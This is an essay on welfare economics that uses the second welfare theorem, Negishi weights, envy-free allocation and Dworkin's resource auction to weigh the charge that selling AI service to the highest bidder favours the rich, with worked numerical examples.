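# Fair budgets first, then the market: the second welfare theorem as a reply to the charge that AI serving paying customers favours the rich

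## Why is AI that follows spending said to favour the rich, and what is the reply?

AI companies sell much of their models' work for money, and a customer who pays more can get more of it. Critics object that this favours the rich. One reply is that governments should make people's budgets fair and then let spending decide who gets the AI. This reply draws on the second welfare theorem, a result in economics. Roughly, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient distribution of goods by first changing what people own and then letting them trade at competitive prices. Economists have long used this reasoning in arguments about housing, schooling and medical care.

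### The objection

Suppose a company has one hour left tonight on its most capable model and sells it to the highest bidder. Victor, who is rich, wants a new plan for the garden of his second house and would pay up to $400. Marta, who is poor, has an eviction hearing in the morning and wants help answering her landlord's claims. She would pay up to $40, most of her food money for the week, so the hour goes to Victor.

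Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for something. It depends on how much good the thing would do her (v) and how much good one more dollar would do her (λ), and is roughly v/λ. Suppose a dollar does Marta twenty times as much good as it does Victor, and set his λ at 1. Victor's $400 bid for the hour then implies a v of 400, and Marta's $40 bid implies a v of 40 × 20 = 800. He bids ten times as much, although the hour would do her twice as much good. An auction ranks people by v/λ, so when λ differs this much between bidders, the ranking is a poor guide to v.

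The factor of twenty is a welfare weight, which is how much one person's gain counts in a sum of everyone's gains. Parents with $50 to spare use welfare weights when they give it to the daughter who cannot pay for heating rather than the son who would save it.

Some economists would reject this argument because it compares one person's welfare with another's. The Polish economist Oskar Lange noted in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1942) that the older theory treated a community's welfare as the sum of its members' welfares, which means weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Lionel Robbins, a British economist, declared such comparisons empirically meaningless in 1935, as Blaug (2007) recounts in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*. On Robbins's view, nobody can say whether the hour would do more good for Marta or for Victor,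 so nobody can claim that the auction put it to its best use either. Most people asked to compare an eviction with a garden would probably do so anyway.

The plutocracy objection is the general charge that allocating by spending gives people influence in proportion to their wealth. It applies even though the company in the example has not cheated or discriminated, and the company need not be a monopolist. Lange thought the same of markets in general. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him the line that capitalism would be "far from maximizing social welfare" even if it matched the textbook model of competition.

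Companies build what sells, so if most of the money comes from people like Victor, developers will focus on tasks like his. People who get more AI work may also earn more, argue a legal case better or negotiate better deals, and so come to the next auction with a larger budget. An essay in The New York Review of Books made the same point about market economies in general, arguing that people who start with advantages in property, skill or education take a disproportionate share of what the society produces, and that nothing in the price mechanism corrects this.

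The objection covers two things that money might buy. The first is AI service, meaning the quantity, speed and capability of AI work done for a particular person or organisation. This is what Victor won, and his hour is an hour that Marta does not get. The second is influence over a model's shared behaviour, meaning the defaults, refusals and values that are the same for all its users. If the model refuses to draft a threatening letter, the company cannot relax that refusal for Victor without also relaxing it for Marta. Rich customers might still have more say over shared behaviour if a company tunes its models to please them. But the reply works best for AI service, because budgets and prices work most simply for things that people can buy in different amounts.

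### The reply

Defenders of the market can grant that the hour went to the wrong person. They blame the budgets the two bidders started with.

A person's endowment is the money, goods, skills and time she has before trade begins. A plumber's endowment includes her van, her savings, her training and the hours in her week. Her budget is what this endowment is worth at market prices. If the going rate for plumbing doubles, her budget grows even though she owns nothing new.

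Now let the government move money from Victor to people like Marta until one more dollar does each of them the same good, say λ = 4 for both. If the hour is as useful to each as before, Victor will pay up to 400/4 = $100 and Marta up to 800/4 = $200. She wins the same auction, under the same rules. (Whether an equal λ is what makes budgets fair is a further matter, and there are rival views.)

The reply is appealing largely because no official has to decide that evictions matter more than gardens, or read Marta's file to judge how strong her case is. Marta may have a cousin who is a housing lawyer, and so prefer to spend the money on a winter coat. She then bids low, Victor gets his garden plan, and she seems to have little to complain about. Abba Lerner explained in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937) that a person who uses her income to the best advantage keeps moving money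 between purchases until the last shilling brings her as much in each use as in any other. What Marta will pay for an hour of AI therefore reflects its worth to her relative to everything else she could have bought. Lerner added in a footnote that this assumes people choose best for themselves. The reasoning also compares purchases only within one person's budget, and the equal λ is what makes Marta's dollars comparable with Victor's.

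The transfer makes Victor worse off, though possibly by less than one would expect from the sum he loses. Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that the rich get much of their satisfaction from having more than others, and that they keep this satisfaction if all rich people's incomes fall together. If Victor mainly wants a better garden than his neighbours have, a tax that also falls on them does him limited harm.

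Connecting this story to the theorem requires three more terms. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If two children each hold the fruit the other prefers, the allocation is not Pareto efficient until they swap. Pareto efficiency has little to do with fairness, since giving one child all the fruit is also Pareto efficient if she wants all of it. Victor's win at the original auction is Pareto efficient too, because giving Marta the hour would make him worse off, and she could not pay him enough to make up for it.

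A competitive equilibrium consists of prices, and the choices people make at those prices, where supply equals demand and nobody can influence a price. A big vegetable market comes close when the stalls sell everything they brought, every willing buyer gets potatoes, and no stall or shopper is large enough to move the price.

A lump-sum transfer is a tax or payment whose size does not depend on anything the person does. A flat $500 payment to every adult resident qualifies, but an income tax does not, because people can reduce it by working less. Blaug gives the example of a tax on everyone whose last name begins with a vowel, which also shows why governments rarely levy lump-sum taxes.

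According to the second welfare theorem, every Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium after a suitable lump-sum transfer, provided the economy meets certain conditions.

### Where the reply comes from

Blaug traces the theorem to debates in the 1930s over how public enterprises should set prices, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have been the first to use the labels "first" and "second", in 1963. The idea of setting fair budgets first and then using the market also appears in another debate of the 1930s, over whether a socialist economy could work at all. Lange's "On the Economic Theory of Socialism" (1936–37) described an economy in which the public owns the means of production but people spend their incomes as they like. But Lange held that when two consumers offer the same price for a good, their needs are equally urgent only if incomes are distributed so that a unit of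 money means as much to one as to the other. This is the condition of equal λ from the auction.

Citizens in Lange's scheme would receive a wage and a social dividend, their share of the return on publicly owned capital. He first proposed to pay the dividend as a percentage of the wage. Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, used an example to show why that was an error. Workers in occupation A produce and earn £2 a week, and workers in occupation B £3. A dividend of 100 per cent brings their incomes to £4 and £6. Since people can move freely between the two jobs, the £2 gap must exactly make up for the harder work in B. If one man moves from B to A and is paid £5, output and his income both fall by £1, so nobody else loses. But £4 would have left him as well off as before, so he is £1 better off. The original arrangement was therefore wasteful, because the dividend had drawn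 too many people into B.

Lerner concluded that the dividend may follow any principle, and may differ between individuals, so long as it is independent of the wage. Lange conceded the point and revised his text in 1938. In the revised version, quoted by MacKenzie (2005) in *Social Dividends and General Rules in Economic Planning*, the dividend must not influence the choice of occupation, and could be paid equally per head or according to age or family size. Such a dividend is very nearly a lump-sum transfer, and Lange described it 25 years before Arrow used the theorem's present name.

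MacKenzie does not think the exchange settled the matter. Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist whose attack on socialism Lange was answering, held that private profit leads people to find out where capital is most useful. If the public collects the profits and shares them out, something else has to motivate that search, and MacKenzie thinks neither Lange nor Lerner explained what would. The same worry applies, in a weaker form, to any plan that pays for fair budgets by taxing the returns on investment.

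In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Lerner argued both for dividing income equally and for letting prices direct production. Richard Musgrave, in *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959), assigned these tasks to separate branches of an imaginary government office. An allocation branch deals with goods that the market supplies badly, a distribution branch deals with who has how much, and a third branch stabilises the economy. Each plans on the assumption that the others have done their jobs. John Rawls borrowed the branches for *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His allocation branch keeps prices competitive, while other branches guarantee a minimum income and break up large concentrations of wealth, chiefly by taxing inheritance. Rawls considered what people get from the market just only where all of these institutions are in place.

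The idea still has defenders. Dapprich (2020), a doctoral thesis on socialist planning, would give everyone an equal number of tokens to exchange for consumer goods or extra leisure. The blog post *On markets and equality* praises the second theorem from a position friendlier to capitalism. It argues that a market has infinitely many efficient outcomes and that the one we get depends on where people start, so a society can choose its outcome by "changing the hands we are all dealt" and leaving the rest to trade. A reader objected that differences in talent and luck would soon bring inequality back, and asked whether starting positions should be evened out at regular intervals. The author replied that outcomes matter as well as opportunities and that he did not want complete equality, but mostly left open how often to even out starting positions.

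### Two versions of the reply

A person who says "fix the budgets and let spending decide" may mean either of two things.

The conditional reply is that spending would be a fair guide for AI if budgets were fair. The policy reply is that AI pricing should be left to the market now, and that governments should correct inequality through taxes and transfers. Ross Starr makes the general case for this policy in his 1997 textbook, which Blaug quotes at length. Starr argues that public provision of housing, education, medical care or child care is "an unnecessary escape from market allocation mechanisms", because the market and lump-sum taxes can together achieve any attainable distribution of welfare. His argument could easily be extended to public provision of AI services.

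The policy reply is sensible. A discount on AI helps Marta only on the nights when she needs AI, whereas money also pays the rent and might have prevented the hearing. An AI company knows little about who is poor, far less than a tax authority does. Even if it adjusted its prices for wealth, it would be doing so for only one good among thousands.

Even so, the policy reply does not follow from the conditional one, which applies only to a world with fair budgets. If the company holds its auction tonight and the legislature takes up redistribution next year, or never, Victor still gets the hour and Marta still goes to her hearing alone. Musgrave's allocation branch could assume that the distribution branch had done its job. A real AI company that did the same would be assuming that its government had already made budgets fair.

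Carrying out only half of the plan, the market without the fair budgets, may not bring half of the benefit. In 1936 Lerner criticised Lange for treating competitive equilibrium as the end when it is only a means. He argued that one would first have to show that an economy closer to the equilibrium is also closer to the social optimum. Lerner was writing about rules for socialist managers, but his point also applies to AI service. If budgets stay as they are, a perfectly competitive market might just deliver the hour to Victor more efficiently.

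The reply also depends on two unsettled facts. Starr's argument depends on lump-sum taxes, and the economist William Baumol, whom Blaug also quotes, called the second theorem a "fairy tale" because he thought governments could not carry out such transfers. AI service would also have to be the kind of good the theorem covers, sold by companies too small to influence its price.

None of this refutes the conditional reply. Someone can believe that spending would be a good guide if people had fair budgets and still want AI companies to help Marta in the meantime. The policy reply might also be right for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Perhaps any rule a company used instead of prices would serve Marta even worse than the auction does, but showing this would require evidence about how those rules work.

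## What does the second welfare theorem prove?

An economy with two people and two goods shows what the theorem claims. Ann and Ben share 100 hours of AI service and 100 units of food. Ann's utility is 0.5 ln(AI) + 0.5 ln(food), and Ben's is 0.8 ln(AI) + 0.2 ln(food), so Ben cares more about AI than Ann does. The logarithms (ln) mean that each extra hour or unit does a person less good than the one before. They also mean that Ann spends half of her budget on each good, and Ben spends 80 per cent of his on AI and 20 per cent on food, whatever the prices.

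Suppose Ann owns 90 per cent of both goods. Ben has 10 hours of AI and 10 units of food, and would give up food for a little more AI at four units per hour. Ann would accept one unit per hour, so both can gain by trading.

We can find the equilibrium price by choosing units of money so that everything in the economy is worth $100 in total. Ann's budget is then $90 and Ben's $10. Ann spends $45 on AI and Ben spends $8. Together they pay $53 for 100 hours, so an hour costs 53 cents. By the same reasoning, a unit of food costs 47 cents. Ann ends up with about 85 hours and Ben with about 15.

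If they own equal shares instead, each has $50. Ann spends $25 on AI and Ben $40, so the price of an hour rises to 65 cents. Ann now gets about 38 hours and Ben 62. The table also shows the case where Ann owns a tenth.

| Ann's share of both goods | Price of an AI hour | Price of a unit of food | Ann ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.53 | $0.47 | 85 hours, 96 food | 15 hours, 4 food |
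| 50% | $0.65 | $0.35 | 38 hours, 71 food | 62 hours, 29 food |
| 10% | $0.77 | $0.23 | 6 hours, 22 food | 94 hours, 78 food |

All three outcomes are Pareto efficient. When trading stops, Ann and Ben would both exchange a little food for a little AI at the same rate, the ratio of the two prices. That rate is about 1.13 units of food per hour of AI in the first row and 1.86 in the second. Since they agree on the rate, no further swap could make both of them better off.

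### The theorem

The second welfare theorem starts from an outcome, rather than from ownership as the example did, and concerns whether some prices and budgets would lead to it. *On the fundamental theorems of general equilibrium* (Maskin and Roberts, 2007) gives a modern version. Take any Pareto efficient allocation in which everyone has some of every good. Suppose that people always want more of everything, that their preferences are continuous (tiny changes in a bundle never cause a jump in how good it is), and that both preferences and production are convex, a condition explained below. Then there are prices, and money transfers that sum to zero, under which each person's best affordable choice is their bundle in the allocation, each firm's most profitable plan is the one the allocation requires, and supply equals demand.

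The proof also gives the size of each transfer:

transfer = cost of the person's target bundle − value of the person's endowment and share of profits

Suppose Ann still owns 90 per cent of both goods and the government wants the outcome in the second row. At 65 cents an hour and 35 cents a unit, Ann's target bundle costs $50 and her endowment is worth $90, so the government transfers $40 from her to Ben. The two then reach the target by trading.

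Arrow and the French-born economist Gerard Debreu each published a general proof in 1951. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) wanted to measure how much an economy loses through inefficiency. This required prices that correspond to an efficient state, and he proved without calculus that they exist. He returned to the result in 1954 in *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (reissued 2013), which defines an equilibrium as a state in which no consumer can do better without spending more and no producer can make a larger profit. The idea is older than the debates of the 1930s. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, the French economist Léon Walras thought that market outcomes and the social optimum rarely coincided, but that taxes and redistribution could bring them together.

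The first welfare theorem is the converse, that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Hammond (1997) points out in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* that it needs much weaker conditions, largely because it assumes that the economy has already reached an equilibrium. A proof of the second theorem has to show that suitable prices exist.

### Why each condition is there

Preferences are convex if a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Without convexity, the theorem can fail. Suppose Ann dislikes mixtures and would rather have 100 of either good than 50 of each. Ben wants the two goods in equal amounts and has no use for an excess of either, so giving each of them 50 hours and 50 units is efficient. But no prices will keep Ann at that bundle, because she can always sell all of one good and end up with at least 100 of the other, and Ben will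 not take the opposite side of the trade. Non-convexity matters less in large economies. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, notes that most of the results survive non-convex preferences when there is a continuum of people, each a negligible part of the whole.

Production must also be convex. It isn't if a company must pay a large fixed cost before it can sell its first hour, and the efficient price may then leave the company with a loss.

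People must also not be satiated, meaning that some small change would always make them better off. Hammond's 1997 chapter shows what can go wrong otherwise in an economy with only one good. Say the good is AI, and Ann owns 90 hours but can use only 60. She has no reason to sell the other 30, because there is nothing else to buy. Ben could use them, so the market equilibrium is inefficient. The proof of the second theorem relies on non-satiation to guarantee that any money left over could make somebody better off.

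Price-taking means that nobody tries to influence prices. This is hard to believe with only two traders, and Hammond makes the same point about any economy with a limited number of people. Suppose Ann owns 90 per cent of both goods and can name the price at which Ben buys. She does best by charging about 2.06 units of food per hour, compared with 1.13 in the competitive equilibrium. Ben then ends up with about 12 hours rather than 15. He would still give up two units of food for one more hour, and Ann values that hour at only about one unit, so a trade that could help both does not happen. It is therefore safer to assume that Ann and Ben each represent a million identical traders.

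Markets are complete when everything people care about has a price, including delivery at a later date or in a particular event. Ben may want twenty hours of AI next spring, but only if somebody sues him. In the theorem, those hours are a separate good that he can buy today. If nobody sells it, he may hoard hours that he will probably never use, even though Ann would gladly have promised him hers for a small fee.

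The basic theorem also assumes there are no externalities, which are effects of a trade on people outside it. If Ann uses her hours to send Ben automated messages, the price she pays leaves out the time he loses, so she will buy too many hours. Hammond describes how extra prices for such effects could in principle make the theorem hold, though harmful externalities make the convexity conditions harder to meet. Public goods also need special prices, because people who receive the same amount of a good may value it differently.

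Finally, the transfers have to be lump-sum. If the government raised Ann's $40 by taxing each hour she sold, she would sell fewer hours, and she and Ben would stop trading before their rates of exchange were equal.

The theorem has one more technical condition, which rules out some extremely unequal allocations. Suppose Ann owns all of the AI and cares about nothing else. Ben owns all of the food, always wants more of it, and would pay any price for his first few seconds of AI. This allocation is efficient because any change that helps Ben takes AI from Ann. But if food has any positive price, Ben will try to sell some and buy AI, which Ann will not sell. If food is free, he will want more than exists. So no prices support the allocation. Hammond calls such allocations "oligarchic", meaning that some people are so well off that they could not all gain even if they received everything the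 others own. Maskin and Roberts avoid the problem by requiring that everyone have some of every good. I don't expect this exception to trouble defenders of the reply, who want to move away from such extremes.

### How the proof works

Most of the proof consists of finding the prices. This example takes the second row of the table as the target and treats the prices as unknown. The steps follow Hammond's 1997 proof, simplified by leaving out production.

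1. Draw a graph with AI hours along the bottom and food up the side. Mark every pair of totals that Ann and Ben could divide so that both are better off than at the target. The point for 120 hours and 120 units belongs there, because each of them could have a fifth more of everything. The actual totals, 100 and 100, do not, because the target is efficient.

2. Since both people have convex preferences, the marked points form a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside. It is then possible to draw a straight line through the point (100, 100) with the whole region on one side. With more than two goods the line becomes a hyperplane, and mathematicians call this step the separating-hyperplane argument.

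3. The slope of the line gives the prices. Here it consists of all totals for which 0.65 × AI + 0.35 × food = 100, so an hour costs 65 cents and a unit of food 35 cents. No total that costs less than $100 lies in the marked region. For example, 90 hours and 110 units would cost $97, so there is no way to divide them that makes both people better off than at the target.

4. Ann's target bundle costs $50. Suppose another bundle, costing only $49, were just as good for her. Ann and Ben could then both be as well off as at the target for $99 in total. Spending a few more cents on each would make both better off for less than $100, and step 3 rules this out. So every bundle that is at least as good as Ann's target costs her at least $50.

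5. Now suppose a strictly better bundle cost exactly $50. Ann could give up a sliver of it and, because her preferences are continuous, still be better off than at the target. She would also have spent less than $50, which contradicts step 4. With $50 she can therefore do no better than the target, and the same holds for Ben.

In the oligarchic case, a person's bundle may be worth nothing at the equilibrium prices. Step 5 then fails because there is no cheaper bundle to move towards.

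Maskin and Roberts give a shorter argument. Suppose the government gives each person their target bundle directly and then opens the market. Everyone can keep what they have, so nobody will accept a trade that leaves them worse off. Since the target is efficient, nobody can gain without someone else losing. So if the market has an equilibrium, the target is an equilibrium allocation. This argument does not use convexity, which matters only for showing that an equilibrium exists.

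The shorter proof also makes the theorem look less impressive. A government that can hand out the right bundles doesn't need a market afterwards. Even if it moves only money, it has to know the target and the prices to arrive at $40, which requires knowing how much Ann and Ben like AI. The reply was attractive because no official would have to find this out.

I think defenders have a good answer if they care about fair budgets rather than particular bundles. The government can divide ownership of both goods equally without knowing anyone's tastes, and by the first theorem the result will be efficient. If someone prefers another efficient outcome, perhaps because Ben is ill and needs more than half, the second theorem shows that, under its conditions, a different transfer can achieve it without abandoning prices.

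### The weights behind a market outcome

The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is 1/λ, where λ is again the good that one more dollar would do them. For Ann and Ben, the market outcome is therefore the one that maximises

(1/λ_Ann) × Ann's utility + (1/λ_Ben) × Ben's utility.

Delong derives the weights in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*. If an allocation maximises a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's benefits, moving a little AI from one person to the other cannot raise that sum. So Ann's weight times her benefit from a little more AI must equal Ben's weight times his. Each of them has already arranged their spending so that a little more AI brings a benefit of λ times its price, where λ is that person's benefit from another dollar. Substituting this into both sides cancels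 the price and leaves Ann's weight × λ_Ann = Ben's weight × λ_Ben, so the person who gets less out of another dollar has the larger weight.

With the logarithmic utilities used here, λ is one divided by the person's budget. When Ann has $90 and Ben $10, her λ is 1/90 and his is 1/10, so the weights are 9 to 1. Maximising 9 × Ann's utility + Ben's utility requires their AI hours to be in the ratio 9 × 0.5 to 0.8, or 4.5 to 0.8, which gives 85 hours and 15, as in the table. After redistribution both have $50, so the weights are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.5 to 0.8. That gives 38 hours and 62, which also matches the table.

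In the formula, a rich person's λ is small, so the market counts her gains heavily, which is the plutocracy objection. In the first row of the table, one more hour would do Ben nine times as much good as it would do Ann, but the market still leaves that hour with Ann. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper similarly says that the greatest weight goes to the desires of "those who have the least need for goods and services". The formula also contains the conditional reply, because a transfer changes λ. Once another dollar does everyone the same good, the market outcome also maximises the plain sum of utilities.

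Economists also use such weights to describe real places. In village India, income and consumption both rise on average from the landless to the big landowners, and a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare treats this gradient as a reflection of the weights in a model where villagers share risk efficiently. This description does not justify the weights. The economist Elizabeth Stanton has written that policies chosen with Negishi weights would be optimal only in a world where global redistribution cannot and will not happen. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on her paper rejects even that, arguing that good policy would count everyone's utility equally whether or not redistribution happens, while Negishi weights, with logarithmic utility, multiply each person's utility by their wealth.

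However, the 9 to 1 figure means something only if the two utilities are on a common scale. If we multiply Ann's utility function by nine, she will make the same choices at every price, but her λ will be nine times as large and the weights will be equal. On the scale used here, doubling everything a person consumes adds the same amount to anyone's utility. Robbins would have called this a value judgement, not a fact. The theorem does not need a common scale, but the claim that the first row treats Ben badly needs one, or some other standard of fairness.

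### Two meanings of "separate"

People often say that the theorem separates efficiency from distribution. This can mean using a separate instrument for each aim, as with Musgrave's distribution and allocation branches. On this basis, lecture slides from ISEG, the Lisbon school of economics, recommend redistributing wealth directly rather than taxing or subsidising particular goods, which would distort their prices and waste resources. The theorem supports this reading, provided lump-sum transfers are available.

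The theorem does not prove the phrase's other possible meaning, that the efficient allocation is the same whatever the distribution and can therefore be worked out before anyone settles who should be rich. That claim is false for Ann and Ben. When Ann's share of ownership falls from 90 per cent to half, her AI falls from 85 hours to 38 and the price of an hour rises by nearly a quarter. In an economy that can produce more AI or more food, this price change would also alter what companies make.

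The second meaning does hold in special cases. The best known is quasi-linear utility, where what a person would pay for a good does not depend on how rich she is. Let Ann's utility be food + 5 ln(AI) and Ben's food + 8 ln(AI), with food serving as money. An hour now costs 0.13 units of food, and Ann ends up with 38 hours and Ben with 62 whether she began with 90 per cent of everything or with half. Only the food differs. Ben ends up with about 3 units of it in the first case and 48 in the second. (If he began with too little food to pay for his hours, even this would break down.)

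Quasi-linear utility is a reasonable approximation for pencils, which cost too little for wealth to matter much. It fits AI service badly if people want to spend a large part of their budgets on it. It also assumes away the plutocracy objection as far as AI is concerned, because another unit of food does Ann and Ben the same good however much they have. Marta's $40 bid was low because she was poor, which is inconsistent with quasi-linear utility.

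This matters for the policy reply because the efficient allocation depends on budgets. An AI company that sells to the highest bidder now cannot assume that the hours would go to the same people after redistribution. That assumption can be badly wrong, as the example of Ann and Ben shows. The company's present customers may not be the ones who would buy most under fair budgets, and other buyers may want different work done.

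### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine which efficient outcome to choose. The third row of the table, where Ann gets 6 hours, meets its conditions just as the second row does. According to Hammond's 1997 chapter, the efficient allocations among n people typically vary in n − 1 independent ways. With two people they form a curve, and with a million people someone would have to choose 999,999 numbers or adopt a rule that determines them.

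Fair budgets may also allow more than one outcome. Ann and Ben's original economy has a single equilibrium for each division of ownership, but other tastes can produce several. Suppose Ann owns 2 units of AI and about 0.77 of food, while Ben owns 2 units of food and about 0.77 of AI. Ann's utility is AI − 1/(8 × food⁸), so she always enjoys more AI but badly needs some food. Ben's utility has the same form with AI and food swapped. Supply then equals demand at three prices for a unit of AI: half a unit of food, one unit and two units. Ann, who sells AI, does best at the highest price, and Ben does best at the lowest.

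Only the middle price treats them alike, and it is unstable. If the price of AI starts slightly above one, demand exceeds supply and drives the price up to two, and if it starts slightly below one, it falls to a half. Hammond warns more generally that an economy may have other equilibria much less desirable than the intended one, and that the intended one may be less stable. The government could avoid the problem by handing out the target bundles directly, since then no equilibrium would leave anyone better or worse off than the target, but it would again have to know those bundles.

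The theorem shows that suitable equilibrium prices exist, but not how an economy reaches them. Real traders have to find these prices, and mistakes along the way can change people's budgets. In the example with the original tastes, Ann and Ben start with equal shares. Before the price has settled, Ben buys 5 hours at 2.5 units of food each, well above the equilibrium rate of 1.86. He still prefers this to not trading. If all further trade is at the new equilibrium price, Ann will finish with about $51.20 worth of goods and Ben with about $48.80. The difference is small, but many such trades could move budgets some distance from where the government set them.

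## What would make starting budgets fair?

Ann could start with 90 per cent, half or a tenth of both goods, and trade would lead to an efficient outcome each time. Choosing between these starting points requires a theory of fairness. The simplest would give everybody the same budget.

### Equal budgets

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Ben envies Ann in this sense if, going only by his own tastes, he would swap bundles with her, whether or not he resents her. The American economist Duncan Foley made the envy-free test known in 1967. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had already written about it, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, as Thomson (2007) recounts in *Fair Allocation Rules*.

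Equal budgets produce an envy-free allocation, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each person could have bought anyone else's bundle.
2. Each person chose the bundle they liked best among those they could afford, so nobody prefers another's.

The result is also efficient, by the first welfare theorem. The economist Hal Varian studied this combination of efficiency and absence of envy in 1974. When Ann and Ben had equal shares, she ended with more food and he with more AI, and neither would have swapped with the other. When Ann owned 90 per cent, she ended with more of both goods, so Ben envied her.

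The test compares bundles using one person's tastes at a time, so it does not require weighing Ann's welfare against Ben's. Robbins's objection therefore does not apply, and Ben can complain about the 90 per cent case without a common scale of utility.

With only two people, the test allows some inequality. Ann could own anything from about 44 to 55 per cent of both goods without either of them envying the other. But Varian pointed out that when tastes vary continuously across a population, the only efficient and envy-free allocations are those with equal wealth.

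An envy-free allocation can still be plainly unfair. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, describes two people who each care about only one good. To adapt the example to AI, suppose a data centre can produce either film effects or legal advice, and Ann wants only effects while Ben wants only advice. If the centre makes only effects and Ann gets them all, the allocation is efficient and Ben does not envy her, because he has no use for effects.

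Equal budgets would prevent this, since Ben would spend his half on advice and the centre would produce some. But Kranich is not fully satisfied with equal ownership either. He asks whether anyone would prefer a bundle that somebody else could have obtained if the resources had gone into different products. Equal ownership always passes this stricter test when there are two people, but it may fail when there are three or more.

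### Dworkin's auction

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for equal budgets in a two-part essay of 1981, "What Is Equality?". It relies heavily on the economists' idea of envy-free allocation, as the *Editors' Note* to Varian's reply points out. Dworkin imagined an auction on a desert island:

1. The survivors of a shipwreck land on an island that nobody owns. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money.
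2. An auctioneer offers the island's resources in lots. Survivors can have a lot split, perhaps because they want half a field.
3. They bid until the market clears. In the summary given in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the auction ends only when nobody wishes to repeat it.
4. Everyone then compares bundles. If anyone prefers another survivor's bundle, the division is not equal.

The auction lets bundles differ because identical bundles, though simpler, would give fishing rods to people who hate fishing. It uses prices to check that the bundles are still equal shares. If many survivors want the field by the stream, whoever gets it must pay many clamshells. Mises Wire, a site that favours free markets, quotes Dworkin's view that the measure of a resource one person receives is "how important, in fact, that resource is for others".

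Dworkin defends markets on grounds of equality, although arguments about equality usually treat them as the cause of the problem. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) remarks on how unusual his defence is. He argues that nobody can work out what an equal share is without knowing what other people would pay. This gives the conditional reply a stronger basis than efficiency alone. If Dworkin is right, an AI company that ignored what its hours were worth to other users could not tell whether it was treating anyone fairly.

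The auction may clear at more than one set of prices, like the market with three equilibria. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* raises this as a problem, because a survivor might prefer what she would have had at the other prices. The envy test compares only bundles within one division, so by that test she envies no one. She might still wonder why the auctioneer chose the prices that suited her neighbour.

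After the auction, one survivor farms seven days a week and grows rich, while another surfs. Dworkin accepts this inequality because he compares bundles over time and includes the work that went into them. A surfer who wants the farmer's money but not her hours has no complaint. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes Dworkin as wanting shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". (His "endowment" covers inborn talents and handicaps, which is not what economists mean by the word.) So choices and deliberate gambles may affect what people have, but the luck of birth should not.

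### Insurance against bad luck

An auction can divide land, but it can't redistribute eyesight. For disabilities, Dworkin asked what insurance people would buy if they had equal budgets of clamshells and faced equal risks. The government then collects the premiums as taxes and pays out the claims as benefits. Suppose one person in a hundred will go blind, and people who didn't know who it would be would buy, on average, $20,000 a year of cover. Ignoring administrative costs, everyone pays $200 a year and each blind person receives $20,000.

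Dworkin treated lack of earning talent as another risk to insure against. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, explains how premiums and payouts would work. Policyholders would pay a rising percentage of what they actually earn, so the scheme resembles a progressive income tax. Claimants would receive the difference between the insured income and what they *could* earn, and would have to prove that they could not earn more. Dworkin expected prudent people to insure for an income below the average but enough for a decent standard of living.

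Brown objects that these rules leave untalented people with less freedom than talented ones. In his example, Jane and John both insure an income at the thirtieth percentile, meaning that 30 per cent of people earn less. Jane then turns out to be able to earn at the eightieth percentile. She can take an easier job, pay a lower premium and still live decently. John can earn no more than the insured amount, even if he works as hard as he can at the job that pays him best. If he cuts his hours, he falls below a decent income, and the insurer pays nothing because he could have earned more.

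Because the premiums depend on income, they are not lump-sum transfers, and the second welfare theorem does not cover them.

### Disability and expensive tastes

Carla and Omar each have $100 a month. Carla cannot use her hands, so she pays $40 a month for an AI that operates her computer, which leaves her $60 to live on. Omar operates his own computer. If the envy test covers only what money can buy, Carla passes it, because she could have bought whatever Omar bought. But she would swap bundles with him if his included working hands.

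Under the standard of equal λ, budgets are fair when one more dollar would do everyone the same good, so her fair budget depends on how the disability affects her. Suppose there is $200 to split between the two of them, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they can spend.

- If the disability is a fixed cost of $40, Carla gets $120 and Omar $80, so that each has $80 after she has paid for the AI.
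- If the disability instead halves the good that she gets from any sum of money, Carla gets $67 and Omar $133.

The second answer looks perverse, since Carla gets less money because she is disabled. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and Responsibility*, trace the paradox to work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen in the early 1970s. To exclude it, Sen proposed that a person who is worse off than another at every level of income must not receive less income.

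Dworkin's insurance does not always avoid the paradox. Suppose someone has an even chance of becoming Carla or Omar and can insure at a fair price. If she wants only the highest expected welfare, she moves money between the two futures until an extra dollar would do equal good in both. This gives the same splits, including the $67. Real people may well dread being badly off more than this calculation allows, and buy more cover. The case for the insurance therefore depends on its assumptions about what buyers want.

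Dworkin thought expensive tastes call for the opposite treatment. Suppose Felix enjoys only films that an AI makes to order at $50 each, and is miserable on $100 a month. Arneson's *Dworkin versus equality of welfare* describes equality of welfare as transferring resources until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal. That would send Felix money from people with cheaper pleasures. Equal budgets would give him nothing extra, because each film uses computing that other people want, and he has as much money as they do to pay for it.

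Equalising welfare would also reward people for having learned to expect a lot. Prospect's review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* cites Sen's observation that men generally grow up expecting more from life than women, so a government that equalised satisfaction would have to give men more resources.

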